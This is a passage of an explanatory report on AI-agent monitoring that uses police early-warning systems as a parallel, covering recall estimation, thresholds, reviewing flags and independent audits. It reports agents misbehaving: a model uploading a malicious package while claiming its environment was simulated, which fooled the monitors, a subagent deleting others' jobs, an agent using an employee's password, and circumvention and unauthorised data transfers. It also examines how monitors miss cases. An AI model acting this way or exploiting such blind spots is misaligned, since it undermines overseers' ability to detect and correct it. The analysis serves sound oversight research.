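One of Anthropic's incidents shows how this could happen. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while writing repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested new offline monitors on the three incidents it had analysed in depth. The monitors caught the other two but would have missed this one, because they accepted the model's explanation. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have accepted it too, whereas one that checked the network records would have had independent evidence.

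### Counting the missed cases

A company can measure false alarms by reviewing its flags. Missed cases are harder to count because they are scattered among trajectories that nobody had a reason to read. In the invented example, the first-stage monitor misses one serious case among almost 10 million unflagged trajectories.

Police departments have the same difficulty. The Chicago model's recall of 22 per cent counts only misconduct that investigators proved. Suppose another 240 officers committed misconduct that nobody proved. If the model flagged them at the same rate as officers with proven misconduct, its recall would still be 22 per cent, but its precision would be about 17 per cent, twice the measured 8.4 per cent. If it flagged none of them, its precision would stay at 8.4 per cent and its recall would fall to 11 per cent. The records can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

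Sometimes the damage is the first sign of a missed case. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of Anthropic's report of the same name, describes an agent that an employee had set to work on a sensitive computing cluster. Offline monitoring did not cover the agent or the subagents it started, and one subagent deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of this only from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

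Partial monitoring also lowers recall. At the time of that report, Anthropic's monitors checked all traffic in some categories, but only 0.2 per cent in others and as little as 0.02 per cent in the rest. If an agent misbehaves over 100 exchanges and a monitor checks a random 0.2 per cent of exchanges, it has an 18 per cent chance of checking any of those 100. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so these rates are out of date.

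### Random samples and the rule of three

The most direct way to estimate recall is to read a random sample of the trajectories that the monitor did not flag. This works well for common misconduct. Suppose that a monitor flags 100,000 of 10 million trajectories for improper shortcuts, and that reviewers find 60 per cent of the flags, or 60,000, correct. They then read 2,000 random trajectories from the other 9.9 million and find eight shortcuts. At that rate the monitor missed about 39,600 cases, so its recall is about 60 per cent. Because the sample contains only eight cases, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 78 per cent.

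In the earlier example, the monitor missed one of the ten serious cases, and the same method is very unlikely to find it. If reviewers read 10,000 of the unflagged trajectories, they have a one in 1,000 chance of doing so.

Reviewers who find no misconduct in a random sample can still estimate an upper limit on its rate. If a fraction *q* of trajectories contain misconduct, the chance that *n* random ones contain none is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*nq*</sup> when *q* is small. That chance is about 5 per cent when *nq* is 3. So if reviewers find no cases in *n* random trajectories, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

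A clean sample of 3,000 trajectories therefore shows that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, reviewers would have to read 3 million trajectories and find no misconduct, which would take 750,000 hours at 15 minutes each. If reviewers would notice only 70 per cent of cases, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.3/*n*.

The same arithmetic sets a minimum number of cases for testing false alarms. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify, with 95 per cent confidence, that a threshold gives no more than 5 per cent false alarms. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the number is 2,995. With only this minimum, the developer has to set the threshold at or above the highest score among these cases, which may be too high to catch much misconduct. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless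 cases to set the threshold, too few to certify even a limit of 10 per cent, so the monitor had no valid threshold. The harmless cases must also resemble the company's real traffic, or the certified rate will not hold in use.

The rule of three shows why some reassuring reports prove little. Anthropic says that researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts for its monitoring of Mythos Preview's training and testing. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not rely on a model's scores, and they saw few important misses. If they had read 160 transcripts in 40 hours, all chosen at random and all clean, that would rule out only rates above about 2 per cent.

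OpenAI's figures involve far more data. In tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, its monitor raised no alert at the highest severity level outside of tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. With 20 million trajectories, the rule would put the rate of such alerts below about one in 7 million. But this bound covers only behaviour that the monitor would grade as most severe. If the monitor never recognises some kind of grave misconduct, that misconduct could occur at any rate without raising such an alert.

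Reviewers can find more missed cases in the same reading time by sampling more heavily from trajectories that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. They must then weight each case by the inverse of its chance of being selected, or they will overestimate the total number of misses.

### Planted cases and independent reports

A company can also plant cases whose answers it knows. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and the second stage of its system surfaced four. The test was realistic because the planted transcripts had to compete with the rest of that day's traffic. However, finding four out of five is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. Finding 90 out of 100 would narrow the range to 82 to 95 per cent. Anthropic also regularly changes the filters in this stage without checking the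 effect on recall, so the result may not apply to the version in use.

The share of planted cases that a monitor catches depends on which cases the testers choose to plant. One of Anthropic's first-stage monitors flagged 96 per cent of conversations from a standard set of sabotage tests, but only 72 per cent of artificial passages of reasoning about harmful actions. It sometimes missed passages in which the model had considered such an action and rejected it. The company would like to catch these too, although a stricter definition of misconduct would exclude them. Both figures are weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

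Reports from people provide another check because they do not depend on the monitor. SecurityBrief New Zealand writes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is good evidence that the monitor rarely misses what employees notice. But employees are likely to notice conspicuous misconduct, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch, so it may miss a larger share of subtler cases. The number of reports also matters. If there were 20, the monitor could have caught them all and still be missing about one in seven such cases.

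A wide search after an incident can uncover missed cases if it covers the right records. Anthropic's first search found three incidents but missed a fourth, because the AI agent the company used to find runs that might have had internet access overlooked a set of them. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The first stage of the wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. People would have needed 2.3 million hours to read them at 15 minutes each, so Anthropic had Claude read them.

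### What each error costs

A false flag in a police department takes up a supervisor's time, may lead to training the officer did not need, and can stigmatise the officer. Worden and colleagues add that other officers who see good officers flagged may conclude that the system is broken. They consider this loss of legitimacy perhaps the most important harm, because supervisors who distrust the system are the ones who have to make it work.

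That seems to have happened in San Francisco. Many officers and supervisors thought the system simply picked out hard workers, and some officers were proud of their alerts. Others resented the paperwork. The volume of alerts strained the sergeant who reviewed them, and supervisors rarely acted on those that passed review, according to the Center for Data Science and Public Policy. False alarms can therefore make correct flags less useful too.

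When the system misses an officer, the department loses a chance to prevent harm to the public and to the officer's own career. These misses are easy to neglect because the department sees every false alarm but may never connect a later incident to the system's failure to flag the officer.

A false flag can harm the people who use an AI agent, even though the agent itself has no career to damage. If the warning system pauses the agent, their work stops. If it sends many alerts about harmless behavior, reviewers may start dismissing them without reading closely. Reviewers also have to read what people wrote to the agent, which may include private or confidential material, and monitoring over long periods requires storing that material. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk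 Report*, and some customers had arrangements under which it kept no data.

A missed case is worse when nobody can undo the damage. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a stolen password database. A flag that comes too late may be almost as bad as no flag. Pramod and colleagues give the example of an agent that agrees at message 25 to send an email designed to steal passwords, and at message 68 sends the stolen data to an attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would come after the data had gone. They therefore count a monitor as successful only if it first raises a flag after the agent commits to something harmful and before it completes the harmful goal. All the monitors they tested did poorly on this measure when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, although the best had an AUC of 0.95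 for telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

A late flag is still evidence of a pattern, but irreversible actions call for a control that blocks them beforehand.

### Setting the threshold

At one extreme, a department that flags nobody has no false alarms, and at the other, a department that flags everybody misses no one. The costs of the two errors determine where between these extremes the threshold should be. Suppose that acting on a flag costs *c*, and that acting on a true case prevents harm worth *B*. If the chance that a flagged case is true is *q*, acting is worthwhile when *qB* is greater than *c*, or

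*q* > *c*/*B*

If a 15-minute review costs $25 and catching a serious case saves $100,000, a review is worthwhile when the flag has at least a one in 4,000 chance of being true. In the invented example, the first stage raised 10,009 flags, nine of them true. Reviewing them all would cost about $250,000 and save $900,000, so the company should do it even though more than 99.9 per cent of the flags are false alarms.

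However, the threshold should depend on whether the lowest-scoring flags are worth reviewing, not on whether the average flag is. If the 5,000 flags with the lowest scores contain only one of the nine true cases, reviewing them costs $125,000 and saves $100,000. The company should raise the threshold to exclude them.

A more costly response needs stronger evidence. If suspending a deployment for a day costs $5,000, the company should suspend only when the chance that the case is true is at least 5 per cent. A first-stage flag falls far short of that. The company can therefore use a low threshold for review and a much higher one for suspension. The Center for Data Science and Public Policy similarly advises police to favour recall when the intervention is cheap and precision when it is expensive.

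*B* should also reflect how often the response works. In their cost estimates, Stoddard and colleagues assume that training prevents a fifth of misconduct. At a precision of 8.4 per cent, a department would then have to train about 60 flagged officers to prevent one of them from having a sustained complaint. That may be worthwhile if the training is a short course, but hardly if it takes officers off the street for months.

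Stigma and the loss of trust and privacy are hard to price, so organisations often limit false alarms instead of weighing costs and benefits. Gao describes both approaches. A company can weigh benefits against costs, or it can choose the threshold with the highest recall that keeps false alarms within a set limit. That limit usually depends on how many reviews staff can manage. If the company in the example can review only 100 flags out of 10 million trajectories, it can tolerate a false positive rate of about 0.001 per cent at the stage where people take over. A fixed limit is risky because it reflects how many reviewers a company happens to employ. If flags just below the cut-off would still be worth reading, the company should hire more reviewers.

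### Common minor misconduct and rare grave misconduct

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much the frequency of misconduct varies with its severity. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses). Clear dishonesty and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. At these upper limits, a million completions would contain 100 circumventions and two unauthorised transfers.

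If the rate of circumvention doubled, the company would see about 200 cases in the next million completions, an increase too large to be plausibly due to chance. It would learn very little from a rise in unauthorised transfers from two to four, because four or more would occur about one time in seven with no change in the underlying rate.

Frequent misconduct also makes it possible to correct for false alarms without identifying each one. If a monitor flags a fraction *m* of all runs, the true rate of misconduct is

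(*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a monitor for improper shortcuts has a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, and it flags 1.5 per cent of runs. The true share of runs with improper shortcuts is then about 1.3 per cent. If the false positive rate is actually 0.6 per cent, the estimate falls only to 1.1 per cent, so a company can follow the trend even with an imperfect monitor.

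This correction fails when there are ten serious cases in 10 million trajectories. The company expects 10,000 false flags and sees 10,009 flags in total. A false positive rate of 0.101 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent would add 100 false flags, ten times the number of serious cases. The company can count the serious cases only by examining each flag.

It therefore makes sense for a company to track minor misconduct statistically and to review possible grave misconduct case by case. A system designed only to catch grave misconduct may discard the data needed to track minor misconduct. In two incidents during Mythos Preview's internal use, the model mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic's first-stage monitor flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of misconduct. Counting every first-stage flag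 by type and deployment would take very few resources, and a rise in the count could prompt a closer look even when no single flag would justify one.

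## Reviewing the flags and checking the reviewers

Since most flags are false alarms, a warning system depends heavily on the people who decide which ones to pursue. They have to pick out the few true cases from a long list, and a poor reviewer can close those cases and leave a record suggesting that somebody investigated them. Police departments have seldom tested their reviewers, and a test in San Francisco had a discouraging result. AI companies have barely begun to test theirs, although outsiders have started to examine the monitoring that produces the flags.

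### What a reviewer has to decide

The patrol officer imagined at the start had three complaints in a year, for swearing, tight handcuffs and a rude remark. A reviewer has to judge whether they form a pattern, whether the officer's assignment explains them, and whether counselling or training would help, but does not have to establish that each complaint is true. Los Angeles supervisors, for example, closed flags on the ground that "no pattern of behavior posing potential risk was identified". This standard is lower than the one for discipline, which suits a system that offers help, but it is also vaguer, so two sergeants may disagree about whether the same complaints form a pattern.

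The reviewer needs more than a count to answer these questions. Under Baltimore's policy, reviewers are supposed to read the narrative behind each alert, along with other documents about the incident and the officer's past behaviour. A reviewer also needs to know how many arrests or calls the officer handled over the same period. Even a new system may not provide all this. New Orleans spent $4 million on one in 2016, but two years later it showed sergeants only some of the officers on their own shifts.

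Worden and colleagues recommend telling reviewers which records to consult, how far back to go and what to look for. The reviewers they interviewed in six departments had received no training in this. One internal affairs lieutenant had done all his agency's reviews for years and may have learned from experience, but unless he wrote down his methods, his successor would have to learn them from scratch. Training usually covered the software. Some supervisors first heard of the system when they studied for promotion. New Orleans was an exception, with eight-hour sessions that taught supervisors to find patterns in the data.

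A department can test whether its standard is clear by giving the same flags to two reviewers. Simple agreement is misleading, however, when most flags get the same answer. If two supervisors each close 70 per cent of flags at random, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

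κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

If the two supervisors agree on 79 per cent of flags, kappa is 0.21 / 0.42, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If kappa is low, the department probably needs a clearer standard. The supervisors may also agree because they make the same mistakes, so a high kappa would not prove that they are right.

### Closed flags in three cities

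The sergeant who screened San Francisco's alerts did not improve their precision. The sergeant dismissed 392 alerts, and in 25 of those cases the officer went on to have an adverse incident, about as many as if the sergeant had dismissed alerts at random. The Center for Data Science and Public Policy concluded that the review was "essentially random".

The sergeant also removed far fewer officers than alerts. Of the 395 officers with an alert, 385 still had at least one after the review, so most of the dismissed alerts were about officers who stayed on the list. Three of the ten officers taken off the list had an adverse incident within a year, but ten officers are too few to show that the sergeant chose badly.

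This test is slightly unfair to the sergeant, who was looking for patterns of behaviour, while the centre counted incidents that investigators later confirmed. But if the sergeant recognised patterns that matter, the alerts they passed on should have preceded at least somewhat more incidents than the ones they dismissed.

Denver used a board of managers, supervisors, officers, union officials and one citizen. Over nearly three years from 2009, officers reached the department's limits 232 times, and the board responded as follows:

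| Board's decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| No action | 118 |
| Informal notice to the officer's commander | 84 |
| Notice to the officer and commander, with an informal response required | 28 |
| Formal plan for improvement | 2 |

The board took some action in almost half the cases but required a response in only 30, or 13 per cent. It had six or seven cases a month, so it had more time for each than most reviewers do.

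The Los Angeles police system generated 748 flags from November 2012 to February 2013. The flagged officer's supervisor decided what to do about each one, and more senior officers could review the decision. Supervisors closed 70 per cent of the flags with no action. According to Route Fifty's *Early warning systems fail to flag problem police*, the inspector general who reviewed the system concluded that it took a great deal of staff time and had limited predictive value.

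The closures alone are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the supervisors might have been wrong. Suppose that 75 of the 748 flags, about 10 per cent, concerned officers with a real problem. Careful supervisors and supervisors who choose at random could close the same number:

| | Flags closed | True cases among them | Flags acted on | True cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful supervisors | 524 | 5 | 224 | 70 |
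| Supervisors who choose at random | 524 | 52 | 224 | 23 |

Both groups would report that they took no action on 70 per cent of flags. Perfect reviewers would have taken no action on 90 per cent, so that share is not obviously too high. Worden and colleagues face the same difficulty because they count officers as false positives when a reviewer found no pattern, so the accuracy of their count depends on the reviewer's judgement.

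The simplest remedy is to reread some of the closed flags. A reviewer who did not know the first decision and read 100 closed flags at random would find about one true case if the supervisors had been careful, and about ten if they had decided at random. A department can also compare what happened after closed flags with what happened after the others, as the Chicago centre did in San Francisco.

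Few departments seem to routinely review closed flags. In "Chester", the chief meets unit commanders every quarter to discuss flagged officers. Some past chiefs asked about officers whose flags the commanders had closed, but others asked only about officers receiving an intervention. When a chief asks only about interventions, a commander who closes a flag avoids both the work of intervening and the chief's questions.

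### The officer's supervisor or a central reviewer

In Worden and colleagues' survey, 156 agencies had a second-stage review. The immediate supervisor conducted it in 42 per cent of those agencies, internal affairs alone in 21 per cent and command staff in 18 per cent. Most of the rest used other reviewers or a combination.

An officer's immediate supervisor knows things that the early intervention system doesn't record. Supervisors told Worden and colleagues that they noticed when an outgoing officer became withdrawn, or when one who usually ate with coworkers stopped doing so. They also watched for lateness and for sick days next to weekends, which their departments kept out of the formal system. A supervisor is therefore well placed to tell a busy month from the start of a personal crisis. Even a false alarm can give the supervisor a reason to ask how the officer is doing.

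But Worden and colleagues warn that a supervisor who identifies with subordinates may decide that a problem officer is not a problem. A central reviewer has less reason to protect officers and sees enough cases to learn what is typical. Central review also saves supervisors from repeating the same conversation with an officer whom the system keeps flagging for no good reason.

*A Mixed-Methods Study of Early Intervention System Policy* (Gullion and Ingram, 2024) combines alert data from a large police agency in the south-western United States with supervisors' written responses and interviews to examine how supervisors handle flags. Several characteristics of the officer, the supervisor and the case were associated with whether the supervisor followed the department's policy. This suggests that similar flags did not always get similar treatment, because whether a review follows policy should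 not depend on who the officer or supervisor is.

Some of these characteristics were also associated with whether another alert followed. A repeat alert is an imperfect sign of a failed review, because an officer in a busy post may keep drawing alerts whatever the supervisor does. In the interviews, supervisors considered proper oversight of the reviews one of the keys to a successful system, along with its design and the review process itself.

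Central review has its own weaknesses. San Francisco's sergeant reviewed flags centrally, but distance from the officers did not make the decisions accurate. Baltimore tried to combine distance with familiarity by giving the job to a special unit whose detectives had worked with many of the flagged officers. The unit's commander saw this as a strength because the detectives knew about shootings and injuries that the software did not always record. But their familiarity with the officers may also bring back some of the loyalty that central review is meant to avoid.

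Worden and colleagues favour dividing the work between a central reviewer, who would close most of the false alarms, and the supervisor, who would help with cases that need personal knowledge of the officer. Someone more senior would then check the decisions. This seems the best arrangement, provided the checks include closed cases. Otherwise the central reviewer could close a true case before anyone who knew the officer had seen it.

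### Reviewing an agent's flags

The reviewer of an AI agent has more evidence but also more to decide. In the earlier example, a coding agent found an employee's password and used it to open a settings file. The reviewer must first confirm that the login happened, preferably from the server's own records as well as the trajectory. The reviewer must then find out whether the agent had permission, since the employee might have left the password for it to use. After that, the reviewer must judge how serious the act was and search for similar behaviour in other runs.

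A written standard makes these decisions easier. A firm might decide that using a credential nobody issued to the agent is always a violation. Reviewers then don't have to guess at the agent's intentions, and they are more likely to agree with each other. For vaguer offences, such as taking an improper shortcut, the firm could give reviewers past cases and explain how it decided them.

The severity of a flag should determine who reads it and how soon. In San Francisco, alerts went to the sergeant only every two months, which may be acceptable when the remedy is a training course, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes of the behaviour and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so almost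 nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began. A company should time each stage separately, because a faster monitor would have made little difference in this case.

Delays also grow quickly if reviewers cannot keep up. Suppose a firm receives 60 flags a day and its staff can review 50. After four weeks, 280 flags are waiting, and a new one will wait more than five days if staff take them in order. Reading the most severe flags first avoids this delay for those flags, but staff may never read some of the others. The firm should still review a random sample of the low-severity flags, in case the monitor has graded a serious one too low.

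AI reviewers can work through far more cases than human reviewers can, as Claude did in Anthropic's search for incidents. They also affect what human reviewers see. If an AI summary of the password case mentions the repaired bug but leaves out the login, even a careful person who reads only the summary will close the flag. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring. It could do so by giving some reviewers the summaries and others the full trajectories for the same flags, then comparing their decisions.

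Human reviewers can also misjudge a correct flag after tracing it to its source, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A company that measured only the monitor's performance would have counted this case as a success and missed the reviewers' mistake.

### When a model reviews its own kind

Developers commonly use one frontier model to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an account of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The reviewing model often comes from the same developer, and may be a copy of the model under review, so it may share that model's mistakes. If training has taught a model to treat looking up an answer as ordinary research, a copy of it will probably not flag another agent for doing the same.

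Comparing two reviewers can reveal some missed cases. Suppose that two models separately read the same 1,000 flags, and that one confirms 40 cases and the other 50, with 32 in common. The second model found 32 of the first one's 40 cases, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all the true cases, the total is 50 / 0.8, or about 62. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. In general,

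estimated total = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers each reviewer confirmed and *m* is the number both confirmed. The two models found 58 different cases between them, so they probably both missed about four.

This estimate is reliable only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and the cases they confirm are real. If the flags included another 40 cases of a kind that neither model recognises, the estimate would still be about 62, and the reviewers would seem to miss fewer cases than they do.

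Planted cases can show whether two models tend to miss the same things. Suppose a company plants 100 cases, and one model misses 20 while the other misses 30. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss about six of the same cases. If they both miss the same 18, they share a blind spot. The company could then try a model from another developer, a human reviewer or a check that uses different evidence, such as network logs. A model from another developer is not necessarily independent, since it may have learned from much of the same text.

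Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from misaligned Claude models. Claude could usefully point out a gap in the argument, because readers could check it themselves. But Claude's approval is weak evidence of safety, because the assessment concerns whether Claude models can be trusted.

Companies that review their own models have a conflict of interest like that of a protective supervisor, with more money involved. A confirmed problem may delay a product or require an embarrassing disclosure. OpenAI temporarily slowed its model development after the Hugging Face incident and described the cost as great. These consequences also give developers a reason to find problems before they become incidents, and developers understand their own systems better than anyone else. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published damaging findings about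 their own models. Still, outsiders cannot know how many doubtful flags a company closed unless someone independent can check.

### Letting outsiders look

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring. Charnock and colleagues, who want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring's coverage and accuracy. The exercise tested whether the monitors would raise flags. METR's published account does not mention any assessment of escalation and review, so the exercise provides little evidence about what reviewers did with the flags.

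A similar exercise took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research examined the company's code, documentation and instructions for its monitors, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report, but they too concentrated on coverage and on whether the monitoring system was secure.

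Outside investigators also struggle with the volume of records. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices for their separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but spent six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. Independent investigators may therefore end up relying on the same kind of AI reviewer as the developer.

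Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed the fourth incident, and that it came across the transcripts containing the incident while assembling material for METR.

#### How independent the reviewers are

METR was unusually frank about the limits of its independence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they monitored those models. They could not veto the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. They could also redact that information, and METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant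 to its conclusions.

METR depends on good relationships with these companies and acknowledges that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each omission may have been reasonable, but METR was under much the same pressure as a sergeant reviewing a colleague. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

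METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report had different limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

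The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, which is a good argument for outside review. But the reviewers could not compare the report with the systems it described, so they would have missed anything Anthropic had overlooked.

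Access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. The company would have no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of the first results of this access, agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic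 said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public cannot check much of the reasoning.

#### Permanent assessors and compulsory audits

Charnock and colleagues propose making embedded assessment continuous, because monitoring systems change too quickly for occasional visits. Besides testing coverage and accuracy, the assessors could check the reviewers. They could measure how long flags wait for review, count how many flags the filters discard before a person sees them, and look at how staff handled past incidents. They could also reread a random sample of closed flags to see whether the reviewers missed true cases.

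To protect the assessors' independence, the proposal would have them publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable, and the assessors would disclose whether any redactions affected their conclusions. A waiting period before assessors could join a competitor would protect the developer's secrets. Some senior American bank examiners already face a one-year ban on taking paid work from banks they have supervised. A similar ban on working for the developer would give assessors less reason to please a future employer.

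Publishing reviews may not be enough to get problems fixed. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department appointed a special counsel who reported on it twice a year. In 2003 the counsel criticised sloppy and inconsistent reports in the department's early intervention system, which many people considered the best in the country. By 2009 the department had still not added some of the indicators the counsel had asked for. The final report, issued after the oversight arrangement ended in 2014, said the system "must be overhauled, updated, and expanded".

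To avoid this outcome, Charnock and colleagues propose making a named senior employee responsible for responding to the findings. The developer would publish a plan and report its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government agency if that failed. These steps would make inaction harder to hide, but a voluntary arrangement gives outsiders little power to force a change. Companies that cooperate also face bad publicity and legal risk that others can avoid by refusing.

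From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the law. One requirement is to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A compliance audit is narrower than an embedded assessment. A company could follow its framework even if the framework included little about how staff review flags. The audits would be more useful for agent monitoring if developers wrote time limits for review and regular checks of closed flags into their frameworks, so that an auditor could verify them.

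## How monitoring changes the behaviour it measures

An officer who knows that a third complaint will raise a flag may act differently after the second. A supervisor may record fewer incidents, and a developer may adjust an AI model until its monitor raises fewer flags. These are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The number of complaints is a rough guide to conduct, but once somebody is trying to keep it down, it can fall even if conduct stays the same.

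### Four reasons for fewer flags

Suppose that officers in one police district make 20,000 stops a year and mistreat someone in 200 of them, and that half of those people complain. After the department introduces an early intervention system, complaints fall from 100 a year to 60. Any of four changes could have caused this:

| | Stops | Cases of mistreatment | Cases of a kind the department counts | Complaints recorded |
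|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20,000 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Real improvement | 20,000 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Less activity | 12,000 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Less recording | 20,000 | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| Shift to uncounted behaviour | 20,000 | 200 | 120 | 60 |

If officers make fewer stops, they mistreat fewer people, but they are no better at their jobs and may miss some crimes. Fewer complaints can be recorded because supervisors discourage them or because the public gives up on making them. Officers can also shift from one kind of misconduct to another, for example if they stop swearing at drivers but search more cars without good reason.

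The number of stops helps to identify only one of these changes, a fall in activity. If activity has fallen, the rate stays at five complaints per 1,000 stops, whereas each of the other three changes reduces it to three. To tell those three apart, the department needs evidence that doesn't depend on complaints, such as a random sample of body-camera recordings.

### Staying under the threshold

Several police departments told the Center for Data Science and Public Policy that they were worried about officers slightly changing their behaviour to stay below thresholds. The centre does not say how many officers do this or what they change, so its report is only weak evidence that it happens.

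A department also wants officers to adjust their behaviour somewhat. An officer who becomes more polite after a second complaint has responded to the system as intended. The system has worked less well if the officer stays polite only until the first complaint drops out of the twelve-month count.

A large department could look for such adjustment in its records. Under the gamma–Poisson model used earlier, with an average of 0.3 complaints per officer a year, a force of 10,000 would have about 418 officers with exactly two complaints in a year and 173 with three or more. If one in three of the officers who would have reached three complaints stopped at two, the numbers would be about 476 and 115. A shift that large would hardly ever happen by chance, but the model may fit badly, so the department should also compare the figures with those from before it set the threshold.

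In a force of 500, the number of officers with three or more complaints would fall only from about nine to six, which could easily be due to chance. Most departments are therefore too small to detect this kind of gaming. Even a clear result would not show whether the officers had become more polite or had avoided the public.

### Active officers and risky officers

Many San Francisco officers believed their system mainly flagged those who worked hardest, which would give officers a reason to make fewer arrests. The officers flagged by that city's thresholds were indeed more active, with about 2.8 times as many arrests as other officers and five times as many vehicle pursuits. The Chicago centre's trained model depended less on activity, but the officers it flagged still had about twice as many arrests.

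Stoddard and colleagues tested the claim more carefully in Chicago. They predicted each officer's risk score from the officer's unit, role and recent activity, including arrests, street stops and guns recovered. They then subtracted this expected score from the actual one and flagged the officers with the largest excess. Suppose one officer has a risk of 12 per cent in a busy unit where 9 per cent is normal, and another has a risk of 9 per cent in a quiet post where 2 per cent is normal. The second officer ranks higher after the adjustment, despite having the lower risk, because the excess is 7 points rather than 3.

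Activity and assignment explained 41 per cent of the variation in on-duty risk scores and 18 per cent in off-duty scores. The adjusted on-duty scores still flagged 70 per cent of the officers the original scores had flagged. Where the two lists differed, the original scores predicted misconduct more accurately.

These results refute the strong claim that risk scores only identify busy officers. But 41 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64, is not negligible, and three in ten flagged officers would have dropped off the list after the adjustment. The 41 per cent is also an upper limit on how far activity itself raises the scores, because risky officers may choose busier assignments or make more arrests because of how they police.

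Whether a department should adjust for the number of arrests an officer makes depends on its goal. An officer who makes 200 arrests and mishandles 1 per cent of them harms two people, while a colleague who makes 20 and mishandles 5 per cent harms one. A department that wants to prevent the most harm should start with the first officer, and one looking for bad habits should start with the second.

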